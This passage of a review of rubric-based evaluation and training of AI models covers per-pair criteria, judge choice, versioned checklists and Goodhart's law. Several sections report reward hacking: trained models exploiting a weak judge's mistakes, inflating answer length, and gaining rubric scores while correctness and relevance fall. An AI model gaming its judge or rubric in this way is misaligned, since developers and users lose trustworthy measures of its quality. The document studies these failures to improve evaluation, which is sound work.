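In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further and generate new criteria for every pair of answers. A model judge first lists the differences between the two answers, then uses a general guideline to choose criteria and weights that fit those differences. It rates the answers against each other on each criterion, from −2 to 2, and a program combines the ratings. Separate checks handle definite requirements such as word counts. On the RewardBench v2 test, this method scored 90.7, against 86.2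 when the judge wrote the criteria from the question alone.

Jia and colleagues also trained a model with these verdicts. It averaged 71.3 on five tests, compared with 68.4 for a model trained with a conventional system that gives each answer a single unexplained score. Over two thirds of that gain came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, and the score on another fell slightly.

Pair-specific criteria keep much of the flexibility of comparative judgement and add reasons that people can inspect. But two verdicts may be based on different criteria. Letter B might beat A on tone and C on security, and neither result would show how B does on criteria applied to all three letters.

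Criteria can also change during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to errors made by the model being trained, but keeps the requirements that the first rubric was meant to capture. Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, object to changing criteria while a system is using them, because an apparent improvement might come from an easier target. They build criteria from the task and a few first attempts, freeze them while an AI agent revises its work, and allow changes only between rounds. On one set of office tasks, the share that the agent completed successfully in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0%. The method needs many more model calls than a single attempt, and Feng and colleagues did not compare it with other ways of using those calls or test it in reinforcement learning.

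### The same rubric with different judges

If a rubric turned judgement into measurement, it would matter little who applied it. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October by training the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same medical rubrics but five different model judges. The last column comes from a smaller test that cut off long answers.

| Judge used in training | HealthBench score | Answers that reached 4,000 characters |
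|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | Not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 42.9% |

Changing the judge moved the score by up to 0.043, about half of the largest gain from training. With the same rubrics but gpt-oss-120b as judge, the model learnt to give very long answers. It scored 0.208 in the smaller test, below the untrained model's 0.266, probably because the length limit cut its answers short.

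The judges in this experiment read the whole rubric and gave one rating, so each could weigh the criteria differently. Scoring each criterion separately might narrow the differences. The study also covers only one small model, and its HealthBench margins of error don't account for random variation between training runs. GPT-4o-mini trained the highest-scoring of the five models and also graded the test, but the rankings stayed similar when a judge from another company regraded the answers.

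Averaging two judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307, between the scores each judge produced alone. The score rose to 0.347 when the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most were ignored. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring these answers could miss a safety problem that only one judge noticed.

### When criteria become targets

Criteria drawn from expert judgement can therefore still need judgement to apply, and some need more than others. In the study of cultural objects, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers 98% of the time about whether a cane was white, which makes that criterion close to measurement for GPT-4o, but only 39% of the time about whether braille cells were valid.

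Even a criterion that anyone can apply may stop indicating quality once people or models try to satisfy it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. Suppose the best tenant letters all mention a phone number, offer help and apologise for the disruption. An adviser could reasonably turn these features into criteria. If the association then pays drafters for meeting them, it may receive long letters that contain all three but don't give the moving date until the second page. The adviser hadn't listed a prominent date as a criterion because all the letters they had read had one.

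Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in medical answers. They separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the model being trained increasingly learnt to exploit the judge's mistakes. Among criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. In training with a stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

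The stronger judge did not solve the second problem. Leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

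The balance of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the balance, and they ran each training set-up only once. Their evidence that quality fell comes from holistic verdicts by AI models. These models might share a bias, but the bias would have to be strong to explain such a complete reversal.

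Weighted sums also allow an answer that misses a critical criterion to recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains. Under the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, meeting an important criterion (0.7) and an optional one (0.3) makes up exactly for missing an essential one (1.0). Mandatory criteria, as in KWBench, prevent this compensation.

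Other remedies make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training. Random omission may stop a model from relying too heavily on a few easy criteria, but it cannot supply missing ones, which have to be found by examining the outputs again.

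### Keeping versions of the criteria

If criteria have to change, evaluators need to know which ones produced each result. In *Agentic Artifact Creation*, a survey of AI systems that build things such as documents, videos and software, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) propose a "versioned acceptance specification". It would record the fixed requirements, the preferences that have changed, the evidence for each verdict and who judged what. It would also let evaluators accept several results without ranking them. When a requirement changes, evaluators would discard the approvals that depended on it and recheck only the affected work.

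*DRAFT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional design work, already keeps records of this kind. It links each requirement to the point in the conversation where it arose and to the version of the file under review. Evaluators may drop a requirement only if they record a reason.

Suppose 36 of the association's 40 letters pass version 1 of its checklist. Version 2 adds a ban on listing empty flats. The association rechecks the 36 letters for that fault alone and finds it in three, so 33 pass version 2. If 35 of next year's 40 letters pass version 2, the drafters have improved, but comparing 35 with the original 36 would make them look slightly worse.

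Version numbers don't show whether a change was good. An association that wanted better results could delete its hardest criterion and call the shorter list version 3. Wang and colleagues recommend that someone independent approve changes to protected criteria, because better results don't show that a system has improved if it lowered its own standard. They present their proposals as hypotheses, and there is still little evidence for them across different kinds of work.

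Someone also has to notice when the checklist needs a new version. The adviser who already reads a random sample of letters to deter drafters from exploiting it could do this too. If the adviser keeps rejecting letters that passed, the association should find out why before it pays any more bonuses.
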